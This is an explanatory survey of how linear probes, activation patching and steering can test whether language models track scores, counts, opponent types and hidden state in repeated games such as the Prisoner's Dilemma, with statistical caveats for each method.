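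Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could not train a probe to predict the model's own choice, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct favored defection on all 100 prompts, which left no examples of the other choice to learn from. An earlier version of their paper reported some success in decoding the equilibrium action, which in this game is defection, but they later traced that result to having combined data from two versions of their code.

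### Moves that the prompt doesn't list

Both experiments listed every past round in the prompt. They show that information about the opponent's moves reaches the point where the model chooses its own move. In Llama 3.1 70B, a linear probe can decode at least the first and latest moves at that point. The model could have got this information by attending to the list, and neither experiment tests whether it retains moves when the prompt doesn't list them.

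If the rounds are still in the conversation but not in a list, researchers can use nearly the same procedure. They would present the same games in both forms and compare how well probes recover each round's move. Each form needs its own probe because the model may represent a move differently in a conversation than in a list. As with questions about the game, researchers would also have to remove any earlier replies that reveal the move.

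If the rounds are gone from the context, a probe can't find more than the remaining text reveals. The model computes its activations **h** from the prompt, so for any missing move *m*,

I(*m*; **h**) ≤ I(*m*; prompt),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran would be a convenient place to see this, though they didn't test it. Before round 14, their prompt shows only rounds 4 to 13, so one could try to decode the opponent's move in round 3.

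A probe could predict an opponent's missing move every time if the opponent always defects, because it defects in every visible round. The probe might also do better than 50% against an opponent that flips coins, because the model's later moves are still in the prompt and may depend on the missing one. For example, the model may have defected in round 4 because the opponent defected in round 3. If a program chooses both players' moves by flipping coins, nothing in the prompt depends on the missing move, so accuracy should be 50%. A consistently higher score would point to a mistake in the experiment, such as including a total that reveals the move.

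A more informative test would keep all the rounds in the prompt but restrict which tokens can attend to them. Suppose that in a ten-round game with random moves, researchers block every token after the list of rounds from attending to the line for round 6. The lines for rounds 7 to 10 can still attend to it, so the model could copy the move forward as it processes them. If a linear probe at the last token still recovers the round 6 move, and does so far more accurately than on an untrained model with the same block, the trained model has carried the move forward in an accessible form. If the probe works only without the block, the model was probably retrieving the move from the round 6 line when choosing its next move.

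## Testing for scores, counts and opponent types in activations

If a probe recovers the opponent's round 6 move from the activations where the model chooses its own move, then information about that earlier move is present at that point. Recovering the score in the same way does not prove that the model computed it, because a linear probe may be adding up ten payoffs that the model represents separately.

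Let *a* be 1 if the model cooperates in a round and 0 if it defects, and let *b* be the same for the opponent. With the standard payoffs, the model earns

1 − *a* + 4*b* − *ab*

points in that round. This is 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only the opponent does, 0 if only the model does, and 1 if neither does. In the ten-round game from earlier sections, the player cooperated six times, the opponent five times, and both in the same round four times. The total is 10 − 6 + 20 − 4 = 20.

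Now suppose that the activations **h** before round 11 contain each payoff separately, so that a linear probe can read the payoff of round *t* as **w**_t · **h** + c_t. Adding up the ten probes gives

(**w**_1 + … + **w**_10) · **h** + (c_1 + … + c_10),

which is just another linear probe. A researcher who trains a probe to predict the score can end up with exactly these weights. It will output 20 for this game even if no part of the model has combined two rounds.

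A probe can approximate the score even if the activations contain only the moves. It can't compute the product *ab* from separate moves, but 1.25 − 1.5*a* + 3.5*b* is close to the payoff. For the ten-round game, this formula gives a total of 21 instead of 20. Because the approximation is close, the two players' defection counts nearly determine the score at a fixed round.

R² is also a lenient measure here. After ten random rounds, scores have a standard deviation of about 6.1 points, so a probe with an R² of 0.9 still has a typical error of 1.9 points. An error that size is enough to confuse a score of 20 with one of 22, and the earlier choice between 2 certain points and a coin flip depends on such differences.

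### Stricter tests for a score

All of these tests should compare games at the same round, since otherwise the round number alone predicts most of the score.

Researchers could train the probe on games that differ only in rounds 1 to 5, then test it on games that differ only in rounds 6 to 10. If the model stores ten separate payoffs, the probe should fail, because the last five didn't vary in its training data. If the model adds the payoffs into one running total, the probe should still work, because a change in round 8 affects the activations in the same way as a change in round 3.

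**Testing on longer games.** A probe that adds up ten separate readings has no weights for round 15, so it should miss the points from that round. A probe could also fail on a model that has combined the payoffs, if the model stores their average. A probe that learned to multiply the average by ten to get the total at round 10 would give half the correct total at round 20. Researchers can check whether the errors on longer games match this pattern.

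A probe on activations can be compared with a linear probe on the raw history, but the comparison is only useful for quantities that aren't close to linear in that history. A linear predictor given the list of payoffs gets the score exactly right, and one given only the moves comes close, so no probe on activations can beat them by much.

Two such quantities are easy to get from a game. The first is the score, compared across games with the same cooperation counts. It still varies a little, because it depends on how often both players cooperate in the same round. If the order of the moves is random, a linear predictor that sees the separate moves can do no better than guess the average. So if a probe succeeds on a prompt without payoffs, the model must have combined the two moves of each round, though the probe could still be adding up the rounds.

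A probe can also test whether the model's activations encode if the player has defected an odd or even number of times. A linear classifier given ten random moves can get this right at most 62% of the time. If a probe on the activations does much better, the model has combined moves from different rounds.

### Probes for counts

No published study appears to have applied these tests to a running score in a repeated game. The closest evidence is about counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examines the activations of the same six open-weight models that struggled to count items in mixed sequences. When the models read a sequence of identical items, a linear probe in the early layers recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, but accuracy was clearly lower by the last layer.

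The same paper tested the probes on longer sequences, beyond the point where each model lost count. At the earliest layer tested, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, but only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as before that point in five models and 0.06 times as fast in the sixth. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. So some information about the size of the count remained in these longer sequences, but the probes could not recover the exact number at any layer.

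In a sequence of identical items, the count is also the length. The experiment separated the two by mixing other items with those to be counted. The probes then recovered the count and the length along nearly perpendicular directions, so the recovered count was not just the length. However, the number of target items is a sum of yes-or-no facts, like the number of cooperations, so the probes may have done some of the adding.

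In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) used linear probes to recover counts with an R² above 0.99 from the intermediate layers of transformers that often miscount. Garcia concludes that the models represent the count but can't output it, because the directions that encode it are nearly perpendicular to those that produce digits, with cosines of at most 0.032.

Neither result is conclusive. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so values up to 0.032 are roughly what unrelated directions would produce. It would be more surprising if an intermediate layer already used the output directions. A probe can also reach an R² of 0.99 by adding up the items itself if the activations contain them separately.

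Garcia also retrained the part of the output layer that produces digits. When the model had to answer with a single digit, its accuracy rose to between 60.7% and 100% across four tasks, but it was 0% when the model could generate text freely. Because the retrained weights are a linear readout of the final activations, they may have learned to count, like any other linear probe, instead of using a count that the model already had.

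Shan and colleagues found much less when they looked for the final count at the point where the model answers. A simple classifier choosing among ten possible counts was right only 24% of the time if the model hadn't reasoned in writing, compared with 99% if it had. They used only 100 inputs per condition, but the finding shows how much results depend on the task and on where one looks.

### The opponent's strategy and type

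Sobotka and colleagues provide the best evidence from games. They trained linear probes to predict the opponent's strategy, which is its fixed probability of choosing action A. In all three models, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers.

This doesn't show that the models had worked out the strategy, because the proportion of A's in the list is a good estimate of it, and a linear probe can approximate that proportion from the separate moves. For Llama 3.1 70B, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the past moves, payoffs and round number instead of activations, and it did almost as well as the probe. The strategy probe also worked best at layer 10, the earliest they tried, where the activations are still close to the text.

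This affects how to interpret their finding that acting on the decoded strategy would usually have earned more than the models' own play. The information available to the models did support better play, but the probe may have done much of the computation needed to estimate the opponent's strategy from it.

The result for the opponent's *type* is more convincing. The prompt describes two possible opponents, and the model must infer which one it faces. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, so a history with many A's suggests the second type. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same history would suggest the first. A linear predictor gives each A a fixed weight, so it can't treat A's as evidence for the first type in some games and for the second in others. As expected, the predictor trained on the raw information did no better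 than chance.

Linear probes on the activations of the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. They couldn't have done this if the activations had contained only separate copies of the history and the two descriptions, so the models must have combined these nonlinearly.

The model evidently has to process the text for many layers before a probe can easily read the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues used the description-length measure from the previous section to calculate how much the activations at each layer shorten the description of the correct types. Activations in the early layers did not shorten it at all. Those at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B shortened it by a factor of 1.85, and those at layer 50 of Qwen3 32B by 1.82. Gpt-oss 20B reached only 1.20. The lack of any saving in the early layers is some evidence that the probe did not just exploit an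 accidental combination of inputs, which even an untrained network can produce because it combines its inputs nonlinearly.

### More steps of inference

Sobotka and colleagues then made the type harder to infer.

| Setting | What distinguishes the two types | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One step | How often they play A | Estimate a frequency and compare it with two numbers |
| Two steps | How often they play A in red rounds and in blue rounds | Sort the rounds by color, estimate two frequencies and compare both |
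| Three steps | Their payoffs | Work out the equilibrium strategy for each set of payoffs, then compare the history with both |

The probes' accuracy fell from above 75% with one step to below 65% with two. With three steps, it stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. The models' own answers got worse too.

Lack of evidence in the history is unlikely to explain the drop. In the one-step example above, someone who applied Bayes' rule to 15 rounds would identify the type about 92% of the time. In the two-step example from Sobotka and colleagues, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so seven red rounds are enough to identify the type more than 99% of the time. Closed models that reasoned in writing did better with two steps than with one.

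The models might also have represented the answer in a form that linear probes miss. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a small neural network with two hidden layers as a probe. Its accuracy declined in the same way, with the largest drop again between one step and two. This makes it more likely that the models had trouble combining the information, although this probe could also have missed the answer.

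It's harder to say that the number of steps caused the decline, because the prompts also differ in length and in the number of strategies they describe. Working out an equilibrium is also a different kind of problem from sorting rounds by color. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompt the same and vary only how many of its parts matter for the answer.

Other work on games shows why the method of measuring a representation matters. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding good moves. They then measured how clearly different facts about the board separated the activations along the main axis of a two-dimensional map. Their measure was an F-statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. In the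 middle layer they studied most closely, the F-statistic for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training, while the F-statistic for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194.

This fits the idea that models mainly represent facts they can read directly from the prompt. But a fact can be easy to decode without accounting for much of the variation between activations. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which facts dominate without adding or removing any. A low F-statistic therefore doesn't rule out that the models had worked out the strategic situation.

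Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the *Jacobian lens* instead of training a probe on opponent types. This method estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to write later. While their model was reasoning about its next move, words about punishment were among the top candidates in 70% of segments against tit-for-tat and 68% against grim trigger, compared with 59% against an opponent that always cooperates and 56% against one that always defects.

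The words seem to be a better guide to how unpredictable the opponent looks than to its actual type. The highest figure, 74%, was for the opponent that flips a coin and never retaliates, so this probably isn't a representation of which opponents retaliate.

### Updating a belief round by round

A player that keeps a running belief about the opponent's type should update it by Bayes' rule after each move. For the two types that play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63, each A should raise the log-odds of the second type by log(0.63/0.28) ≈ 0.81, and each B should lower them by log(0.72/0.37) ≈ 0.67. These amounts are the same in every round.

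Sobotka and colleagues decoded the models' beliefs after every round and compared each change with the one required by Bayes' rule. In early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' stated beliefs did. But by round 10, the correlation between the decoded changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount in response to early moves, but by too little in response to later ones.

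One possible explanation is that the model keeps an average where Bayes' rule needs a sum. Let Λ_t be the correct change in log-odds after round *t*, and let M_t be the average of these changes so far. Then

M_t − M_(t−1) = (Λ_t − M_(t−1)) / *t*.

In round 10, a new move changes the average only a tenth as much as it changes the sum. If the probe's readings also contain a constant amount of noise, the noise will increasingly hide these shrinking changes, and the correlation will fall. Attention produces averages easily, so this decline would not be surprising.

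An average has the same sign as the sum, so a model like this would still favor the correct type, but it would be less sure than it should be after a long history. Sobotka and colleagues didn't test this explanation. To test it, one could multiply the decoded log-odds in each round by the round number and check whether the changes then match Bayes' rule.

### A test with failed logins

Small models may not keep even a short count. An experiment in August 2026 tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and a simulated login system. A user can always read, but can write only after logging in. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the number of failures to zero. A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in violation of the rules.

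The experimenters generated about 4,000 sessions, with irrelevant events mixed in, and had the model read them. The current state never appeared in the transcripts, and the third failed login produced the same error message as the first two. They then trained a linear probe to predict the state from the activations after each event, and tested it on new sessions.

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, all six states | 88.6% |
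| Classifier on the text, without activations | 76.9% |
| Always guessing the most common state | 20% |
| Probe, when the state depends on the order of events | 80.8% |
| Best possible result without knowing the order, same cases | 60.4% |
| Probe, two failures or locked, when order matters | 50.8% |

The first five rows are good evidence that the activations reflect more than which events occurred. The probe did far worse on an untrained model. The probe worked best at layer 4, but a test with meaningless labels showed that probes on early layers could partly memorize the wording. The experimenters therefore used layer 18 for their main results.

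The probe could tell most states apart, but it distinguished two failures from three no better than chance (last row). Probing other layers did not give meaningfully better results. Accuracy rose only to 56% when the experimenters put the rules at the start of the prompt.

However, these cases require a little more than counting to three. The order of events matters, because the model has to count only the failures since the last reset. A model that counted every failure but never reset the count to zero could also fail.

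Right after a failed login, the probe correctly classified the state with two failures 82% of the time. Its accuracy on this state fell to 34% after two to four irrelevant events and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because it misclassified the account as locked. For accounts that were locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96%.

The experimenters interpreted this as the model becoming more certain that the account was locked. But a locked account stays locked, while a user with two failures may soon log in or fail again, so long quiet stretches may have been more common after lockouts in the training sessions. The probe could then have learned to associate quiet stretches with locked accounts, and it would show the same pattern even if the model's activations did not encode whether the account was locked.

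### Can a failed probe show that no count exists?

When a probe gives the wrong state, the model may have stored the wrong count or no count at all. The login experiment used a *split-half test* to tell these apart. The experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compared their answers on cases the original probe had got wrong. If the model had stored a clear but incorrect count, both probes should have found it and agreed. They agreed only 34% of the time, although the original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in its wrong answers, so the experimenters concluded that the model had kept no count.

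The test is easy to run and useful, particularly as a warning against trusting a probe's confidence. But low agreement is evidence only that the model didn't store a consistent wrong count in a form the probes could read, and it doesn't show that the model stored nothing.

The 34% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two probes with random outputs of "two failures" or "locked" will agree half the time, and will both be wrong a quarter of the time. Whether 34% is high or low depends on which kind of agreement is counted and how many states the probes could predict. The pattern with irrelevant events also complicates the figure. If both probes tend to predict "locked" after a long stretch of irrelevant events, they should agree often in those cases, so it would help to report agreement separately for short and long stretches.

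The choice of cases can also make the test give a low figure when the model does store the correct count. If the signal is weak, the original probe will make mistakes in the cases where the signal is hardest to read, and two probes trained on half as much data will often disagree about those same cases.

A linear probe can also miss a clear signal. For example, a model might distinguish two failures from three using two features, each +1 or −1, that have the same sign after two failures and opposite signs after three. If every combination is equally common, each feature on its own is +1 half the time whatever the count, so a probe trained by logistic regression scores 50%, even though the product of the features always identifies the count. Two probes each trained on half the data would not agree reliably either. A nonlinear probe, like the one Sobotka and colleagues used for opponent types,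 could check for this.

The count might also be stored at a different token. The experimenters looked at the activations after each event, but the model may store information about a failed login at the tokens where it appears and retrieve it later.

Above all, the model only read the sessions. The experimenters did not ask it whether the account was locked or let it try to log in. They had planned to tempt it into breaking the rules but did not run that test. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no need for the count did not, at the points tested, hold it in a form that a linear probe could read.

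### Updating while reading, or only when asked

A model can handle a changing state in two ways. It can update the state as it reads each event, or it can keep the events separate and combine them when a particular result is needed. In the second case, a probe will find no total beforehand, even if the model can give the right total when asked.

Tang and colleagues tested this with short texts about seven boxes. Each text says where some objects are, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Nothing before that phrase shows which box the model will be tested on. They trained some probes on the activations at the last word to predict which box each object was in, and others to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase.

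For objects mentioned in the text, probes for the full arrangement of objects in CodeLlama-13B were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for just the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Llama 3.1 70B also showed little sign of the full arrangement. Probes also could not find an updated state for the affected box at the end of each instruction. The models seem to have collected the relevant facts only when the text named the box.

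They don't seem to have applied the instructions one by one at that point either. If they had, earlier contents of the box should have been easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Instead, both were easiest to read in about the same layers.

By contrast, in models that Li and colleagues trained to follow rearrangements, later layers combined longer and longer stretches of the sequence. Tang and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the difference. Their texts name every object and box, so a model can often find the answer by looking back. Li and colleagues also required their models to give the full order after every step, which makes an up-to-date state much more useful.

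The evidence from the boxes is limited. With the same type of prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a box less than 30% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B at most 56%. A model that often gets the contents wrong may not represent the correct arrangement, so there may be nothing for a probe to detect. Probing for the full arrangement was also harder because each object's location had to be classified as one of seven boxes or "not present", with few examples of each object in each place.

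Models can use quite crude shortcuts to answer questions about state. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object made the models less likely to name it, whichever box the instruction mentioned. When a text said to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. In the original test each object existed only once, so this shortcut gave correct answers. A model asked for its score could similarly rely on how often each player defected.

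Models may keep a running total in simpler cases. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports an experiment that replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items of a sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the sequence continue. The final answer matched a count continued from the other sequence in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. The activations for those last few items evidently carried information about the whole sequence.

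This result doesn't depend on a probe, so it can't be due to a probe doing the addition. But in a row of identical items, the total is also the position in the row. It may be much harder to keep a separate count of cooperations in a mixed list, or a score that goes up by 0, 1, 3 or 5 points at a time. It could also matter whether the model is told in advance that it will have to count.

In most repeated games, the prompt ends with a request for the next move, and an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma gives the model no reason to add up its points before choosing. In a relevant result from Sobotka and colleagues, probes identified the opponent's type about equally well whether the descriptions of the two types came before or after the history. When the descriptions came after, the model couldn't have compared the types while reading the moves. If it did so when they came first, this gave it little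 advantage.

Researchers could test the same thing for scores by giving a model the same ten rounds in three prompts. The first would end with a request for the next move, the second would end with "How many points do you have?", and the third would put that question before the rounds. In each prompt, they would look for the running total in the activations at the end of every round's line (13 after round 6, for example) and at the last token. If the model always tracks the score, the total should appear at every line in all three prompts. If it tracks the score only when the question comes first, the total should appear at every line only in the third prompt. If the total appears only at the last token, and only when the prompt asks for it, the model is adding up the rounds on request.

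## Testing whether the action depends on the information

Researchers can test whether a model's choice depends on its running score or its opponent's last move by editing the history in the prompt, which works with any model, or by changing the activations directly.

### Matched histories

Editing a single move usually changes several quantities at once, so researchers need edits that change one quantity and affect the others as little as possible. Here are four edits to the ten-round game from earlier sections.

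| Edit | Opponent's last move | Opponent's cooperations | Player's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Swap rounds 9 and 10 | Defect | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Make the opponent cooperate in round 2 | Cooperate | 6 | 23 | 23 |
| Exchange the opponent's moves in rounds 2 and 5 | Cooperate | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Swap rounds 4 and 5 | Cooperate | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Swapping rounds 9 and 10 makes the opponent's last move a defection without changing any totals. If the model cooperates in round 11 after the original history and defects after the swapped one, it is probably responding to the opponent's last move. But it might instead be responding to its own last payoff, which also falls from 3 to 0, or repeating the last word in the list, which would produce the same moves as tit-for-tat.

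A model may be copying moves from the history. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave Llama-3-8B histories in which both players had made the same move in every round. When the options had the neutral names "Circle" and "Square", the model assigned a probability of 85% to 93% to the repeated move. When the options were "Cooperate" and "Defect" and both players had always defected, it assigned only 61% to 64% to defecting. Researchers can rule out direct copying by giving the two players' options different names, such as A and B for the model and X and Y for the opponent.

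The score shouldn't matter in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so testing whether a model uses it requires the choice described earlier between 2 certain points and a coin flip for 0 or 6, with a bonus of 10 for finishing on at least 22. Changing the opponent's move in round 2 to cooperation raises the player's score from 20 to 23 and leaves all later rounds unchanged. The player should take the certain points with 20 and flip the coin with 23. A model that switches in this way must be using something about round 2, but it may not be the score, because the change also means that the opponent has cooperated once more and the two players' scores are level.

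Swapping the opponent's moves in rounds 2 and 5 avoids both problems. The player cooperated in round 2 and defected in round 5, so the swap gives it 3 more points in round 2 and 4 fewer in round 5. Its score falls from 20 to 19, but the swap doesn't change either player's cooperation count, the five-point gap between their scores, or the last five rounds. A player with 19 points should flip the coin. If, across many pairs of histories like this one, a model takes the certain points with 20 and flips the coin with 19, it is very likely using its score.

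Swapping rounds 4 and 5 is a control because it changes neither the totals nor the recent moves. It shows how much the choice shifts when only the order of old rounds changes. In all these comparisons, recording the probability of each option is better than recording only the model's choice, since an option that drops from 90% to 60% is still the most likely.

### Responses to the last one or two rounds

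Existing experiments have tested models' use of recent moves much more thoroughly than their use of scores. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told each model the result of the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and asked for its next move. They repeated this 50 times for each possible result, calling the options L and R. This table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

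| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the model had cooperated | Only the other player had cooperated | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-5 behaved like Claude, except that it cooperated only 27 times when it alone had defected.

The other player's last move made a large difference to every model's choice when the model itself had just cooperated, but it made no difference to Claude or GPT-4o when they had just defected. Whether a model uses the other player's last move can therefore depend on its own last move, and a test that only looks at choices after the model has defected could wrongly suggest that these two models never use it.

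GPT-4o's responses match grim trigger, but the prompt described only one round, so they can't show whether the model would search a longer history for a defection. Pal and colleagues also tried prompts with two past rounds. When both players had cooperated in the latest round, four of the five models cooperated regardless of what had happened in the round before. Claude did not cooperate if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round. GPT-5 would cooperate after the other player exploited it, but only if it had exploited the other player one round earlier. Its choice therefore depended on both rounds together, which requires more than looking up the last move but far less than keeping a running total.

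The strategies also depend on the prompt's wording. Llama cooperated fairly often after a defection when the prompt mentioned "several rounds", but played grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, whether this was 1% or 50%.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues had the models play each other for ten rounds with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt gave the exact length, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. When the prompt gave only a minimum of ten rounds, GPT-5 always cooperated. So GPT-5's choice depended on how far the game had progressed, which it could have worked out by counting the rounds or read from the prompt. The other four models cooperated in the last round even when given the exact length. They may still have kept count, since a model may prefer to cooperate even when it knows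 that defecting would earn more.

### Actions that never change

Some models choose the same action whatever has happened. Using the measure introduced in the first section, *Instrumenting Failure* tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. It compared them with an equilibrium strategy, which does as well as possible against a perfect opponent. The equilibrium strategy varied its action with the state of the game in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. Among these, the model's action never varied in 10, varied within some groups of comparable prompts in 20, and varied within every group in 8.

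In eight more combinations, the reference strategy didn't vary its action either. A constant action doesn't indicate a problem in those cases, just as a player who always defects in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma isn't overlooking anything.

The results changed a lot with the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, the action never varied in 16 of the 46 combinations. At 0.2, this number fell to 5. The state of the game may have shifted the models' probabilities without changing the most likely action, and a little randomness made these shifts visible. Or the randomness itself may have produced different actions, regardless of the state. Comparing the probabilities for matched histories would distinguish these explanations.

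In some runs, the models also received a record of earlier hands. At temperature 0, the record made their actions more varied in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game where such a change was possible, but in only 4 at temperature 0.2. The experiment had no control with equally long but irrelevant text, so the added length may explain part of the effect.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

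A model can predict its opponent correctly and still not respond sensibly. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call the ability to predict others' actions *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to others *functional theory of mind*. They measure adaptation by regret, which here means how many fewer points a player earns than it would with the best response to its partner.

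In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would score, on average, 1 point less per round than one that always won.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
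| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. The predictions may not require much understanding, because after fifty rounds of "Rock" a language model can continue the pattern without representing anything about an opponent. The models also made their predictions in response to a separate prompt.

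Riemer and colleagues also told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. With a reminder to maximize its reward, its regret fell to 0.15 in Rock, Paper, Scissors. When they removed the history but left the partner's move and the payoffs in the prompt, regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. When they kept the history and removed the payoffs instead, regret was only 0.10. The model was therefore relying heavily on the history, perhaps by repeating choices that had won before, and couldn't reliably work out the right move from the partner's move and the payoffs.

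They ran the same tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the results are weaker evidence of whether models use predictions. Defecting is best against a partner that always makes the same move, whichever move that is, so a player doesn't need to predict the partner's move.

A model can also play better than its stated predictions about its opponent would allow. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.07 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, although it predicted its opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54. So when a model answers a question about its opponent incorrectly, its play may still depend on information about the opponent.

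*Instrumenting Failure* compares models' stated beliefs about the opponent's hidden state with their actions at each decision. The actions were a best response to the stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. In the combinations where the action usually responded to the state, two of the models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, while the third was 4 points below it. One possible explanation, other than the models ignoring their beliefs, is that the prompt asking for a belief described an unexploitable opponent, but the prompt asking for an action didn't.

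### Activation patching

Behavioral tests can show that a choice depends on the opponent's last move, but not where in the model this information is or whether the model has combined it with other information. To find out, researchers change the model's activations. One way is activation patching, which Li and colleagues used to study how models follow rearrangements. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's other names.

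Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. With the matched histories above, these would be:

1. Run the model on the original history and save its activations.
2. Run it on the history with rounds 9 and 10 swapped, and record its choice.
3. Run it on the swapped history again, but replace the activations at one layer and token with those saved in step 1.

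To measure the effect, one can use the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let *L* be the logit for cooperating minus the logit for defecting. The fraction of the original choice that the patch recovers is

(L_patched − L_swapped) / (L_original − L_swapped).

If *L* is 2 for the original history, −1 for the swapped one and 0.5 after patching, the fraction is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

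The formula is undefined if the two histories lead to the same preference, because the denominator is zero. Researchers should therefore run the behavioral test first. For the score, they would use the choice between guaranteed points and a coin flip, and compare the model's preferences after the histories that give 20 and 19 points.

These two histories also allow a test for a running total. Their text differs only in rounds 2 and 5, and the player's total after round 5 is 12 in one and 11 in the other. Researchers can patch only the activations for rounds 6 to 10, where the text is identical. If the choice changes, these activations must contain information about the earlier rounds, possibly the total. If the model adds up the payoffs at the end of the prompt, it can still use the original payoffs from rounds 2 and 5, so the patch should have little effect.

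A patch can succeed without being informative. Replacing the entire vector at the last token in the final layer always recovers the original choice, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. An unsuccessful patch is ambiguous. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but the model may hold the same information in several places, so that replacing one copy makes no difference.

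Some researchers create the second run by adding random noise to important words instead of editing them. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. In GPT-2 XL, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacing the words with similar ones, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared with word replacement. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes, which can break the mechanism being studied. They recommend word replacement, and swapping two rounds of a game is a version of it.

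They also recommend using the difference in logits rather than probabilities. If a patch lowers the probability of cooperating from 1% to 0.1%, the probability changes by less than 1 percentage point, but *L* changes by 2.3 when there are two options. A researcher who looked only at probabilities could miss a component that strongly discourages cooperation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching a single direction within a vector needs even more caution. Suppose a direction **u** varies with the opponent's last move but has no effect on the choice, while a perpendicular direction **v** affects the choice but has the same value in both runs. A researcher unknowingly patches the direction halfway between them, (**u** + **v**)/√2. If the runs differ by 4 along **u**, the patch shifts the activations by 2 along **u** and 2 along **v**. The shift along **v** changes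 the choice, even though **v** carried no information about the opponent. Patching the whole vector would avoid this error because it would leave the value along **v** unchanged.

### Steering beliefs about the opponent

Steering doesn't need a second run. Researchers choose a vector **v** that should represent a belief or an action, and add a multiple of it to the activations:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

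Sobotka and colleagues used the weights of their linear probes as steering vectors to push models toward a different belief about how often the opponent plays A, then checked whether the models acted as if they held that belief. For comparison, they ran the same game with an opponent that actually played A that often. Steering moved the model's action probabilities closer to those in the comparison game in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose the steering strength from five values, using separate games.

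This is evidence that the steered direction can affect the action. Sobotka and colleagues describe the effect as weak. The 70% figure is consistent with that, since it would result if steering always worked in 40% of trials and had a random effect in the rest (40% + 60%/2 = 70%).

But a perfect player might not score much higher. In the game shown in their example prompt, B earns more than A whatever the opponent does, so a belief about the opponent shouldn't change the action. If all payoffs are independent random draws, as in their games on the opponent's strategy, half of all games have one action that is always better. If results on those games are at chance, even a player that always acts on its belief could score at most about 75%. A clearer test would use only games where the best action differs between the old and new beliefs.

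Steering can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the belief. A large enough vector in almost any direction may do this, so researchers should compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector directly raises the probability of the token "A", the model may choose A without any change in its belief about the opponent.

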